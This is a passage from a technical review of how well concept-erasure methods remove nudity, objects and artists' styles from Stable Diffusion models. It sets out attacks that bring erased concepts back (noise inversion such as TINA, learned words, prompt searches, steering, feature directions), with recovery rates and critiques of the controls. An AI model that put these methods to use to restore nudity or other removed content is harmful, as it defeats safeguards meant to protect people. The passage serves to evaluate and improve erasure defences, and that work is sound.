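| ESD | 76.1 | 82.4 | 32 | 70 | 46 | 70 |
| MACE | 81.7 | 93.0 | 56 | 72 | – | – |
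| RECE | 66.9 | 80.3 | 64 | 74 | – | – |
| AdvUnlearn | 76.8 | 78.9 | 44 | 70 | – | – |
| SalUn | 15.5 | 71.1 | – | – | 58 | 72 |
| ScissorHands | – | – | – | – | 6 | 78 |
| STEREO | 25.4 | 81.0 | 4 | 44 | 2 | 72 |

TINA's advantage is greatest against the methods that best resist text attacks. But UnlearnDiffAtk did slightly better than TINA, at 77% compared with 74%, when Ablating Concepts was used to erase Van Gogh's style.

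Xiang and colleagues found that Concept Inversion's learned word mostly produced portraits of Van Gogh himself instead of other subjects in his style, which explains some of the text attacks' low style rates. TINA avoids this problem because it targets one particular picture.

The tench rates are probably close to the maximum for any inversion. In the experiments by Rusanovsky and colleagues, a classifier recognised tench in only 76% to 78% of the copies, including those from the unedited model. Xiang and colleagues give no rate for the unedited model, so their results do not show how much of the remaining failure was due to erasure.

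The clearest exception is STEREO's result for Van Gogh, where the copies often kept the composition but lost the brushwork and bold colours. Xiang and colleagues suggest that STEREO's adversarial training disrupts the model's internal representation of the style, and that a style is more spread out in the weights than an object is. Whatever the reason, the failures show that the weights affect what TINA can recover.

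### Copying a picture and making a new one

None of TINA's main tests requires a new composition, such as the recovered fish in a different setting. All the target pictures came from the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, which belongs to the same family as the models under attack. The success rate therefore measures how often a picture can be recovered after being converted to noise and back, which is easier than generating a new picture of the concept.

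In principle, a network that has learned nothing can complete the round trip. Imagine one that ignores its input and always predicts the same fixed noise pattern, e. The reverse steps turn the compressed picture z_0 into

z_T = √α_T · z_0 + √(1 − α_T) · e

At the noisiest step, α_T is close to zero, so z_T is almost entirely e, with a faint copy of the picture. If e is typical noise, z_T also has a typical NLL, because the NLL depends only on the sum of the squared entries of z_T. Running the denoising steps removes e and restores the picture exactly. The same network would produce static from fresh random noise.

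Some badly damaged networks come close to ignoring their input. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) tested an EraseDiff model with nudity erased. Its FID on ordinary prompts was 233, compared with 17 for the unedited model, and it kept drawing a clothed person whatever the prompt. When Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted nude pictures on an EraseDiff model, the copies scored 34.1 decibels, almost the same as on the unedited model, and the classifier recognised nudity in all of them.

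The damage to the EraseDiff model was visible in the noise. The gap between inverted and random noise was more than five times the unedited model's for nude pictures and nearly fourteen times for ordinary photographs. Relative distance divides one of these gaps by the other, so its value of 0.54 did not reveal that both had grown.

A little evidence suggests that inversion works better on some images than others. Rusanovsky and colleagues cut a picture of a church into small patches, shuffled them and inverted the result on a model with churches erased. The reconstruction scored only 15 decibels, and the noise had an NLL of about 23,890, roughly seven standard deviations above normal. The NLL for the intact church was 23,050. The network handled the coherent picture better than the scrambled one, which suggests that inversion depends partly on what the network has learned. However, this was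 a single picture, and knowing how buildings look in general might be enough to help with a church. A model that never saw churches in training would be a more informative control.

Polowczyk and colleagues come closer to making new images. They invert pictures of the erased concept into starting noises and blend pairs of these along an arc, which keeps their length roughly constant. A plain average of two unrelated noises of length 128 would have a length of about 90, and diffusion models produce poor images from noise of unusual length. On an ESD model, the blends gave further images between the two originals.

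Coherent blends like these are better evidence than copies, since the network with the fixed prediction would only fade one picture into the other. But they depend on pictures the attacker already has. Polowczyk and colleagues show the blends and use them as fine-tuning data, but don't measure how often the blends contain the concept.

They also report that plain inversion reproduces erased pictures well on ESD but distorts them on MACE, which they take as a sign of deeper forgetting. In TINA, Xiang and colleagues used a more accurate inversion and recovered nudity from MACE more often than from ESD, so the distortion may have come largely from the inversion method rather than from deeper forgetting.

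### One benchmark for words and noise

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) lets readers compare copying with generating on the same models. The study used ESD, UCE and Receler to erase ten everyday concepts, such as airplanes, frogs and trucks, then used an object detector to check for the erased concept in the output.

| Input | New image? | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Receler (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
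| Ordinary prompt | yes | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Learned word | yes | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Noise inverted on the erased model, empty prompt | no | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| Noise inverted on the unedited model, empty prompt | no | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |

For ESD and UCE, a learned word used with random starting noise brings the concept back in new pictures about as often as inversion recovers existing ones. For Receler, erasure appears to fail almost completely under inversion, but the learned word succeeds only a little over half the time. An evaluation based on inversion alone would make Receler look no better than ESD and UCE.

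Weng and colleagues got these rates with plain inversion, which Xiang and colleagues had found inadequate. The results probably differ because the two groups defined success differently. A detector still recognizes a slightly blurred airplane, but blurring can remove Van Gogh's brushwork or make a tench hard to tell from another fish. As in the TINA tests, Stable Diffusion itself generated the target pictures.

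The rates depended heavily on the prompt. They fell to between 71% and 77% when Weng and colleagues replaced the empty prompt with the generic word "image". When the prompt named the erased concept, the rates were 57% for ESD and 60% for Receler, but 91% for UCE.

The last row of the table shows whether the attacker needs the erased model to find the noise. UCE's rate is the same either way, probably because UCE edits the response to particular words and leaves the model nearly unchanged when the prompt is empty. ESD and Receler change the model more, so noise from the unedited model fits them less well. Noise from Stable Diffusion 1.5 worked better on them than noise from version 1.4, even though the erased models were based on 1.4, and it raised both rates to 90%. Weng and colleagues suggest that the mismatch puts the noise outside the region that erasure training covered, but the same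 noise lowered UCE's rate to 78%.

Their proposed defence uses attention maps to find the part of a half-finished picture that contains the concept, and replaces that part with fresh noise. It is as easy to leave out as a filter, but its results hint at where the concept comes from. With an empty prompt, it cut the rates to 35% for ESD, 42% for Receler and 54% for UCE. Much of the recovered concept was therefore in the grid the attacker supplied, and the edited models often didn't draw it again once that part was replaced. An unedited model with an empty prompt might also have drawn something else there, but Weng and colleagues don't report that comparison.

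### Ordinary random noise

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* used ordinary prompts that ask for the erased concept and drew the starting noise at random, with no target picture or search, so every picture was new. It tested 200 nudity prompts with one fixed starting noise, set aside those that failed, and tried the rest with twenty other starting noises.

The erased concept often came back. Nudity appeared in 1% of the later pictures for SalUn, 7% for ESD, 12% for Receler, 22% for MACE, 25% for UCE and 55% for Forget-Me-Not, compared with 70% for the unedited model under the same procedure. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* calls this "probabilistic forgetting" because a prompt that looks safe with one starting noise can fail with another.

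Part of the effect is chance. A prompt that produces nudity one time in ten will pass a single test nine times out of ten. Testing each prompt once is therefore weak evidence about whether that prompt is safe, even though ESD's overall failure rate was again about the same with many noises (12.75%) as with one (14%). Both rates come from a different detector than the earlier 5%.

Erased objects were much less likely to return this way. With 500 random noises for each of ten objects, the erased object appeared on average in 1.2% of pictures from ESD, 1.0% from a method called ACE and 0.1% from Receler, compared with 78% from the unedited model. UCE averaged 2.6%, but its rate for garbage trucks was 14.8%.

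ESD's rate for tench was zero, although TINA returned tench from an ESD model in 70% of cases. So noises that bring tench back exist, but random sampling is very unlikely to find them. Rusanovsky and colleagues call their inverted noises "likely" because they have typical NLL scores, but that doesn't make them easy to find. A random noise has a typical score almost by definition, and nearly all random noises produce other images. However, the comparison isn't a clean measure of erasure because TINA uses an empty prompt, and even an unedited model would rarely generate a tench from random noise without a prompt for one.

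*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* proposes changing how erasure methods choose their training examples. The method generates pictures from a batch of random noises, scores them with a detector and trains mainly on those that still show the concept. In 4,000 pictures, this reduced nudity failures from 510 to 201 for ESD and from 491 to 60 for ACE. It did little for erased objects, which already rarely appeared, though it preserved other objects somewhat better. The attacks used to test it, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk, both search for prompts, so its resistance to a deliberate search over noise remains unclear, and the paper makes no claim about the worst case.

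### Steering the picture as it forms

Someone with the weights can also start from random noise and intervene between denoising steps. In classifier guidance, a classifier judges the half-finished grid, and the program shifts the noise prediction in the direction that makes the classifier more confident:

ε′ = ε − s · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log p(c | z_t)

Here p(c | z_t) is the classifier's probability that the grid shows concept c, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the grid, and s is the steering strength. Reward steering replaces the log-probability with another score, such as similarity to a description. The path search by Zhang, Lin and colleagues optimizes the noise predictions themselves.

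These methods can produce new images because they don't start from a finished picture. But a classifier that recognises garbage trucks contains information about how they look, and strong steering can add that information to the picture. A garbage truck that appears under weak steering is therefore better evidence that the edited weights can still produce one than a truck that appears only under strong steering. Zhang, Lin and colleagues didn't test their search on erased concepts.

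Combining predictions has a similar problem. Classifier-free guidance combines one network's predictions for two prompts, and a program can also combine predictions from two networks. If one of them is the original model, it can draw the garbage truck on its own, so the resulting image, even if it is new, reveals little about the edited model and gives the attacker nothing that the original couldn't provide. Combining predictions from the edited model alone is more informative, since any concept that returns has to come through its weights.

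In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), Kevin Lu and colleagues found that adding more random noise during denoising than standard samplers do made 13 erased concepts easier to recover from ESD-x, ESD-u and UCE models. The noise is random and the method uses no target picture, classifier or training, so it adds no outside information about the concepts.

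## Audits of whether the concept is still in the model

When a search makes a model generate garbage trucks after the concept was erased, the concept may still have been in the model, or a search with enough freedom may have supplied it. Most searches use pictures of garbage trucks as a guide, and some of what those pictures show may end up in the numbers that the search adjusts. A search adjusts 768 numbers for a learned word, 16,384 for a starting noise and 59,136 for a full text embedding.

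Getting from "recovered" to "still stored" takes four premises:

1. The picture really shows a garbage truck.
2. Nobody changed the weights after the erasure.
3. The input carried too little information about garbage trucks to account for the picture.
4. What the weights added was knowledge of garbage trucks in particular, and not just of lorries, bins and streets.

A second detector or a panel of people can check whether the picture shows the concept, and no inference-time search changes the weights. It is much harder to test how much of the concept the input supplied and whether the weights added anything specific.

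Rusanovsky and colleagues avoid the problem by defining a model as remembering a concept if it can generate it, whether the ability comes from training examples or from generalization. This definition suits a developer who only wants to know what users can generate with a released model. It doesn't help determine whether an edit removed anything, because a model that had never seen a garbage truck could still count as remembering one.

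### Models that never learned the concept

The obvious control is to run the same search on a model that was never trained on the concept. If the search succeeds in 20% of cases on that model and 60% on the erased model, only the 40-point difference is evidence that some of the concept survived the erasure.

Pham and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether textual inversion, the technique their attack adapts, depends on the model having seen a concept in training. First, they trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, leaving every 0 out of the second model's training set, and tried to learn a word embedding that would make each model generate a 0. They then tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on four film characters. They searched LAION-5B, the web collection behind the model's training images, and found many images of Sonic and Miles Morales but few or none of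 Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099. In both experiments, textual inversion did much worse on concepts that were absent or rare in the training data.

So a learned word can't make the model generate just any concept. Gwen Stacy is a useful case because she appears in the same films as Miles Morales. Although the model had learned that closely related character, the search for a word that would produce Gwen still worked poorly.

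But Pham and colleagues judged these results by eye and gave no success rates, so there is no baseline to subtract from the 57% they reported for garbage trucks on ESD. Textual inversion also teaches a model a new concept by drawing on related ones it can already generate, so a model that can generate lorries and bins might reach a garbage truck that way. The control also covers only a search over one word. The full-embedding search by Beerens and colleagues, which recovered garbage trucks in 99% of pictures, adjusted 77 times as many numbers, and TINA's noise search adjusts 21 times as many.

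### A scrambled church

The nearest thing to a control for searches over the starting noise is a test with a scrambled picture of a church. Rusanovsky and colleagues inverted the scrambled picture on a model with churches erased and got a poor copy. When they put the copy's patches back in order, a classifier gave it a score of about 0.0001 for "church", compared with 0.99 for the original picture, so inversion had not simply reproduced its input.

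CLIP similarity to the word "church" fell by only 10%, which they take as a sign that the model retains some association with churches. That is doubtful, because CLIP scores vary within a narrow range. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reports scores of about 30 for the concept in pictures from the unedited model, and 20 to 24 in pictures from erased models, where a classifier almost never finds the concept. If the two scales are comparable, a 10% fall is between a quarter and a half of the gap between those scores.

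As another check, Rusanovsky and colleagues generated an image from a very unlikely starting noise and inverted it. Inversion produced a typical noise, but the image regenerated from that noise reached only 19.6 decibels, well below the 25 they treat as high quality.

This check, like the one with the scrambled church, used only one picture. Neither shows that the network has learned churches in particular, because shuffling creates false edges that would be unusual in any kind of picture.

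### Avoidance and destruction

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* approaches the question through what an edit might do to the model. With guidance, a generator draws a picture x for the prompt c with probability roughly proportional to

P(x) · P(c|x)^α

where P(x) is how readily it draws x without a prompt, P(c|x) is how well x fits the prompt, and α is the guidance scale. Kevin Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of erasure, which correspond to the two factors. Avoidance changes the effect of the prompt. The words "garbage truck" now lead somewhere else, but the model is as able to draw garbage trucks as before. Destruction lowers P(x) for pictures of garbage trucks and leaves the pull of the prompt intact, so the prompt leads to the nearest thing the model can still draw.

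The researchers used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artists' styles, then tried several ways to bring each concept back. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column gives accuracy on concepts the edit should not have affected.

| Method | Ordinary prompt | Learned word | UnlearnDiffAtk | Half-made picture, 5 steps | Half-made picture, 10 steps | Added noise | Other concepts |
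| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

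For all four methods that keep more than 70% accuracy on other concepts, a learned word brings the erased concept back in at least 32% of images. The three methods that limit this to about 6% or less all lose considerable accuracy on other concepts.

Gradient ascent looks most like destruction, since a learned word did no better than the concept's plain name. General damage can't fully explain this, because the unedited model's pictures passed the same classifier 78% of the time, which means that other concepts lost about a third of their accuracy under gradient ascent while the erased one lost nearly all of it. But the damage may also have made the search for a learned word less effective, since that search follows gradients through the damaged network. UnlearnDiffAtk did better on these models (6.5%) even though it can use only real words. It checks many candidates along the way, but its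 successes still show that the learned word missed some inputs that work. Pham and colleagues similarly noticed in 2023 that models that resisted their attack could also produce poor pictures for unrelated prompts.

Kevin Lu and colleagues also made each edit gradually stronger and tracked what the model generated in place of the concept. With gradient ascent and task vectors, the images moved steadily away from the original and settled on one consistent substitute. With both versions of ESD, the substitutes were more varied. The distinction predicts this pattern, but they acknowledge that avoidance can also produce consistent substitutes. Ablating Concepts does this by design, using a chosen anchor.

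### Half-made pictures, holes and added noise

In the half-made picture test, the original model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the erased model does the rest. At the handover, the picture is still mostly noise but already has a rough layout. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against RECE only 7.2% of the time, yet RECE finished 36.5% of the five-step pictures as the erased object. STEREO's rate rose from 3.2% after five steps to 21.2% after ten. The low figure that HiRM's developers quote for STEREO matches the five-step result.

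The later the handover, the more of the picture the original model has drawn, and after 49 steps almost any network would "recover" the concept. The models erased by gradient ascent serve as an accidental control. They also received ten-step pictures but finished only 3.2% of them as the erased object, so the original model's ten steps don't determine the result on their own, and UCE's 62.1% must depend heavily on UCE's own weights. STEREO's 21.2% is harder to interpret, because gradient ascent trains a model to do badly at the concept. Such a model may ruin a picture that a model with no knowledge of garbage trucks would have finished quite well from the outline.

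Inpainting supplies even more information about the concept. The program blanks out a square in the middle of a picture of the concept, and the erased model fills it in. The classifier still recognised the concept in 61.7% of pictures from gradient ascent and 69.1% from UCE, compared with 77.7% from the unedited model. Because the square covers about 19% of the picture and the classifier judges the whole, these rates mostly measure the part that the model didn't draw.

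CLIP similarity inside the square is more informative. It was 29.5 for the unedited model, 26.9 for UCE, 24.8 for gradient ascent, 23.9 for ESD-u and 22.7 for STEREO. ESD-u scored below gradient ascent here, but their order is reversed in every recovery test in the table. The model edited with task vectors, which had resisted the learned word, convincingly filled a hole in Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Kevin Lu and colleagues argue that a model with no knowledge of a concept should not be able to do this, but a model can continue the brushstrokes around a hole without having retained information about Van Gogh's style.

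The added-noise test is the least open to the objection that the test itself supplies the concept. The noise is random, so only the choice of picture could add information about the concept. The program made 24 pictures for each prompt, with different amounts of extra noise, and kept the one that CLIP scored as closest to the concept. Choosing one picture out of 24 supplies less than five bits of information, far too little to describe a garbage truck. The concept returned in 28% of cases on ESD-u, and in those cases it must have come from the weights.

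It is less clear how much the extra noise contributes. An ordinary prompt already succeeded on ESD-u 1.0% of the time, and at that rate 24 independent tries would include at least one success in 21% of cases. In *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on other concepts and erasure methods, and it succeeded in 4% of cases with a single picture and 39% with the best of 24. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from repeated attempts.

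On the project page for *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, the team reports that an additional test using classifier guidance revealed traces even in models that had resisted the other tests. The classifier may have supplied some of those traces. The team concludes that most erasure methods rely on avoidance. The random-noise result supports this well for UCE and the two versions of ESD.

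### Putting back what the edit weakened

Shi and colleagues' method, SAE-Audit, examines a network's internal values using sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that express those values as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a long learned list. SAE-Audit finds the features that respond less to a concept after the edit than before, then adds the missing response back.

To test cats, for example, they write pairs of prompts that describe the same scene with a cat or with a dog. They keep the cases in which the original model draws the cat and the erased model doesn't, and measure how much each feature changes when "cat" replaces "dog". Let μ_N be the average change in the original model, s its standard deviation, and μ_E the average change in the erased model. The score of a feature is

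A · (1 − R), with A = |μ_N| / s and R = μ_E / μ_N

where R is kept between 0 and 1. Suppose a feature changes by 2.0 in the original model, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and by only 0.2 in the erased one. Then A is 4, R is 0.1 and the score is 3.6. If the feature still changed by 1.8 after the edit, R would be 0.9 and the score 0.4.

The thirty best features, spread over three places in the network, and the original model's average change on each of them together give a direction v. While the erased model draws, the program adds a multiple of v to its internal numbers h:

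h′ = h + α · v

The direction is the same for every prompt, starting noise and position in the image. For comparison, the program also adds a matched random direction, made by shuffling the same values among other features.

Shi and colleagues tried this on six erasure methods and thirteen concepts. For nine of the concepts, the table gives the percentage of test cases in which a detector found the concept. A dash means too few cases passed the initial check. They tried two rules for choosing the places in the network, and the table gives the result from the rule that worked better for each pair of method and concept.

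| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle | 100 | 100 | 100 | – | 100 | 81 |
| Truck | 96 | 79 | 62 | 71 | 34 | 80 |
| Cat | 74 | 10 | 76 | 72 | 62 | 81 |
| Fire hydrant | 69 | 18 | 92 | 100 | 56 | 69 |
| Nudity | 71 | 48 | 59 | 74 | 77 | – |
| Seurat | 94 | 55 | 78 | – | 91 | 81 |
| Pikachu | 9 | 3 | 0 | 21 | 6 | 25 |
| Van Gogh | 12 | 0 | 15 | – | – | – |
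| Monet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A concept counts as recovered if its own direction beats the random one by at least 20 percentage points and passes a significance test. That happened in 26 of the 28 usable pairs involving objects or nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 involving styles, characters and logos. Seurat was the only painter whose style was recovered. Under the better of the two rules, the average success rate was 40% with the concept's own direction, 4% with a direction for some other concept and 2% with a random one.

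Some of the high rates fail the first premise, that the picture shows the concept. For most of the 100% rates for bicycles, repeated frames fill the pictures and the person in the prompt disappears. A person detector found someone in 1% of these pictures, compared with at least 99% before the direction was added. Some of the near misses for cats show fur with no cat. The pictures that count as Seurat have a dotted surface, and in the two pairs that Shi and colleagues rechecked, the result was sensitive to whether "pointillism" was available as a competing label.

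Shi and colleagues describe these results as exploratory because they made some of their choices after seeing test results. They then rebuilt the test for cats on UCE, using new scenes and fixing all their choices in advance. With the cat direction, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for the random direction and 21 for the original model. That is about a third of the original model's rate, well below the 76% in the table. The cat direction still has a real effect. In a sample of pictures from the same pairing, three human raters recognised a cat in 12 of 20 with the cat direction and in 2 of 20 with a random one.

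The zeros for Monet are weaker evidence of erasure than they appear, because the detector recognised Monet in only 47% of the unedited model's pictures. Learned words and optimized prompts also failed to bring the style back. But Monet returned in 88% of cases on ESD-u when Shi and colleagues used a cruder direction, adding the average difference between the original model's responses to the two sets of prompts without selecting features. Those pictures had the brushwork but not the composition.

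### Where the cat comes from

Every direction in SAE-Audit comes from the original model, which could draw cats. Shi and colleagues leave three explanations open. The edit may have weakened a signal that the rest of the network can still use to draw a cat. The direction may bypass the edit because of where it enters the network. Or the direction may contain enough information about cats for a network with general drawing ability to construct one.

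The random directions show that not every disturbance of the same size undoes the erasure, but they don't answer the last of these points. A random direction contains nothing about cats, so if one had brought cats back, the concept would have to be in the weights. Since only the cat direction works, the information about cats could have come from that direction.

The one large exception is bicycles erased with SDErasure, where a random direction succeeded in 7 of 16 cases. Only 16 of 40 candidates passed the initial check, compared with 28 to 38 for the other methods, so this edit was probably already weak.

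An early version of the cat direction also worked on prompts that don't mention cats. Shi and colleagues added it to 40 prompts for dogs on an ESD-x model with cats erased. The detector found a cat in 29 of the pictures, up from 2, while the number with a recognisable dog fell from 32 to 20. The direction therefore does more than unblock the word "cat", but this result doesn't show whether the model still stores the concept or the direction supplies it.

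The weights arguably contribute a lot, because the direction is identical at every spot in the picture and so can't specify that two ears go above a face. When a whole cat appears in a sensible pose, the arrangement must come from the network. The pictures of fur without a cat are what one would expect when the network fails to supply that arrangement. But the network can also generate dogs and foxes, and it might be using their layout for the cat.

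SAE-Audit can't easily settle this by testing a model trained from scratch without cats. The direction is defined in the original model's internal coordinates, and the new model would almost certainly organize its activations differently, so the direction would be close to meaningless there.

### Reading the erased concept from the weights

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, TRACER, that identifies which concepts a developer erased, and how many, without generating any images. It uses the edited weights, the original weights and a list of ordinary words. TRACER subtracts the original weights from the edited ones. If ΔW is the change to a weight matrix and c is the embedding of a word, the edit changes the matrix's output for that word by ΔW·c. Words for which this change is large are candidates for the erased concepts.

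Suppose each embedding has two numbers, the matrix has one row, and ΔW = (−0.5, 0). The output changes by −0.5 for "church" at (1, 0), by −0.4 for "chapel" at (0.8, 0.6), and not at all for "golf ball" at (0, 1). TRACER would pick "church" first, then look for the word that best explains the rest of ΔW. Here "church" explains all of it, so "chapel" doesn't count as a second erased concept. With real models, TRACER also gives less weight to directions that most words share, combines the evidence from all the changed matrices, and stops when the leading candidate no longer stands out.

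On Stable Diffusion 1.5, TRACER identified a single erased object every time for all twelve erasure methods that Deng and colleagues tested, including STEREO and AdvUnlearn. When several objects had been erased, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the exact set, and TRACER's lowest score was 94%. TRACER takes seconds, while generating pictures with both models and comparing them for each candidate is slower. That approach is also less accurate, and on ESD it ranked the erased concept first in 82% of cases.

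The edited file therefore still contains information about which concept was erased. An edit that destroyed the model's ability to draw churches would leave the same kind of mark, so TRACER's success is not evidence that the model can still draw one. It does suggest a privacy risk. If a developer erases the faces of people who asked for it, anyone with both the original and edited weights and a list of names may be able to work out who asked. A developer can avoid this by never publishing the original weights, but Stable Diffusion's are already public.

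### What each control can establish

| Control | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same search on a model that never saw the concept | How often the search produces the concept by itself | Searches with more freedom than the one tested |
| A scrambled picture | Inversion depends on what the network has learned about pictures | Whether it has learned this concept |
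| Random noise that brings the concept back | The concept is in the weights | How easily a deliberate search would find it |
| A random direction that fails where a chosen one works | The content of the direction matters, and not just its size | Whether that content reveals the concept or supplies it |
| A half-made picture that only some edited models finish | The result depends on the edited weights | Whether general drawing skill would be enough |
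| A comparison of the two sets of weights | Which concept the developer edited | Whether the model can still draw it |

By these standards, there is strong evidence that the concept remains in models erased with UCE and ESD, because it returns under random noise as well as deliberate searches. The evidence is weaker for STEREO, where adding noise recovered the concept in about 1% of cases and using a learned word recovered it in about 6%. The high recovery rates for STEREO come from TINA, which starts from a finished picture of the concept. None of the tests by Kevin Lu and colleagues recovered much from models erased with gradient ascent, but those models had also lost a good part of their ability to generate other things.

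A cleaner experiment would train two generators the same way, except that one would never see a garbage truck. Researchers would then erase garbage trucks from the other and run the same search on both. Pham and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits comes closest to covering half of this design, but neither of its two models had anything erased.

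## Mathematical limits on robust erasure

The edits that best withstood a search often did the most harm to other concepts. Better methods might avoid that harm, or it might follow from how a model represents concepts. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026) argue in *You Can't Have It Both Ways* that some of it is unavoidable, and they derive a formula for the minimum. They reason that a developer who wants to remove horses has to change the network's internal response to every input that might produce a horse. Some of those responses are close to the ones for donkeys, so the edit also changes how the network responds to donkeys.

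### Measuring the overlap

The formula is about activations, the numbers a network computes internally while it draws. Wang and colleagues read them from one cross-attention layer halfway through denoising and average them over the picture, so each prompt p gives one list of numbers, Φ(p). A concept's activation region is the set of lists from all the prompts that make the original model draw that concept. They widen each region to include everything within a distance ρ of it, then define the overlap coefficient κ as the share of the target's region that other concepts also occupy:

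κ = volume(target's region ∩ all other regions) / volume(target's region)

At κ = 0, the target concept occupies a part of the space that no other concept does, and at κ = 1, other concepts cover all of that part.

Nobody can compute these volumes directly, so Wang and colleagues estimate κ from samples. For horses, they run 50 prompts containing "horse" and the same 50 with "donkey", "pony" and so on in its place. They count the horse points that are about as close to a point from a neighbouring concept as horse points typically are to one another. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the estimates of κ are 0.89 for dogs, 0.82 for bears, 0.81 for horses, 0.77 for cats and 0.27 for castles.

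The estimates depend on the layer and step at which the activations are read. The estimate for castles is 0.27 at step 25 of 50 but 0.77 at step 10, and it ranges from 0.00 to 0.39 across six layers. The ranking of concepts varies less, and Wang and colleagues mostly rely on the ranking.

### The bound

In the theorem, an edit is ε-robust if, for every text prompt, the chance that the edited model generates the target is at most ε. The preservation error γ is an upper bound on the average distance the edit moves the activations for prompts about other concepts.

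The argument then goes as follows:

1. Before the edit, a prompt in the horse region produces a horse. After an ε-robust edit it does so with probability at most ε, so the probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε.
2. Suppose the probability can change by at most L for each unit that the activations move. Then the activations for that prompt must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Prompts about other concepts also land in the shared part of the horse region. If a share κ of them do, and they move as far as the horse prompts, the average movement over all of them is at least κ times that distance.

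This gives

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε)/L

With ε = 0.1 and, for illustration, L = 1, the minimum disturbance is 0.81 × 0.9 = 0.73 for horses and 0.27 × 0.9 = 0.24 for castles. Rearranging the formula to ε ≥ 1 − Lγ/κ gives the minimum leakage for a given disturbance γ. A developer who tolerates γ = 0.4 can't get ε below 0.51 for horses, but the formula sets no such limit for castles. Perfect erasure with no disturbance is possible only if κ = 0.

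Even then, the erasure may not be clean, because the theorem only gives a lower bound on the disturbance. A poorly designed method can do far more harm than that minimum.

### What the proof takes for granted

Step 2 assumes smoothness. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared hundreds of pairs of prompts that differed by a synonym, a change of scene or a change of subject. The probability of drawing the concept never changed by more than 0.174 per unit of distance. With L = 0.174, the minimum movement is 4.2 for horses and 1.4 for castles. But 0.174 is only the largest rate of change they found, and the true L may be larger, which would weaken the bound.

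They also ran this check entirely inside the original model, whereas the proof compares the original model with the edited one. The proof's comparison is harder to defend because an erasure method can act after the point where the activations are read. For example, a filter that blanks out finished pictures of horses achieves ε = 0 without changing any activation, whatever the value of L.

Another assumption rules out such cases by requiring every robust edit to move the activations of every target prompt by at least some distance Δ. Wang and colleagues tested this with six methods that erase horses. On average, the activations for horse prompts moved by 6 to 16 units. For all six methods, the activations for ponies, donkeys and deer moved further than those for castles and cars. With TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons tied to the target, the averages were 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for the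 related animals and 3.1 for the unrelated things. This is good evidence that edits also affect similar concepts. It is weaker evidence for the assumption, because the assumption concerns every prompt rather than the average, and because some of the six edits were far from robust. For example, the model edited with ESD still drew horses for a third of the prompts that only hinted at them.

Step 3 also assumes that at least a share κ of all prompts about other concepts land in the overlap. This assumption appears only in the appendix, with the proof. But κ is a share of the horse region, not of the prompts. Wang and colleagues' main tests use 65 concepts, and horses have seven close neighbours among the other 64. If only those seven land near horses, they make up at most 11% of the prompts, not 81%. The formula is more plausible for close neighbours than for everything else a model can draw.

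The proof has a bigger gap in how it handles prompts that never produced the target. Robustness only forces a prompt to move if it used to produce the target. If the original model draws a horse from a prompt with probability h, smoothness requires that prompt to move by at least (h − ε)/L. For a donkey prompt that never produces a horse, h is 0, so the prompt doesn't have to move. The proof covers such prompts by extending the minimum displacement "by continuity" to everything within ρ of the horse region. Smoothness doesn't justify this, because it also implies that a prompt that never produces a horse is at least 1/L away from one that always does. Assuming that nearby donkey prompts move as far as horse prompts comes close to assuming the collateral damage that the theorem is meant to prove.

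It follows only that the images generated for prompts about other things whose pictures contain horses, such as jockeys at a racetrack, must change. The full formula is better treated as a testable hypothesis about how edits behave.

Finally, γ measures movement inside the network, not damage to pictures. Smoothness means that a small movement can't change the output much, but a large one may leave it unchanged. For example, a model retrained from scratch would have completely different activations and might draw donkeys just as well.

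### Thirteen methods

The main experiment tested thirteen erasure methods on five concepts: dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles, except that SAeUron couldn't handle castles. A CLIP classifier then labelled images generated from prompts that named the target concept, hinted at it without naming it, or asked for similar concepts. The table shows seven of the methods. SEOT, which is new here, adjusts the text embedding during generation. Values in the last column are relative to the unedited model.

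| Method | Named target gone (%) | Target returns from hints (%) | Neighbours kept (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 20.9 | 80.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strongest setting | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 98.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

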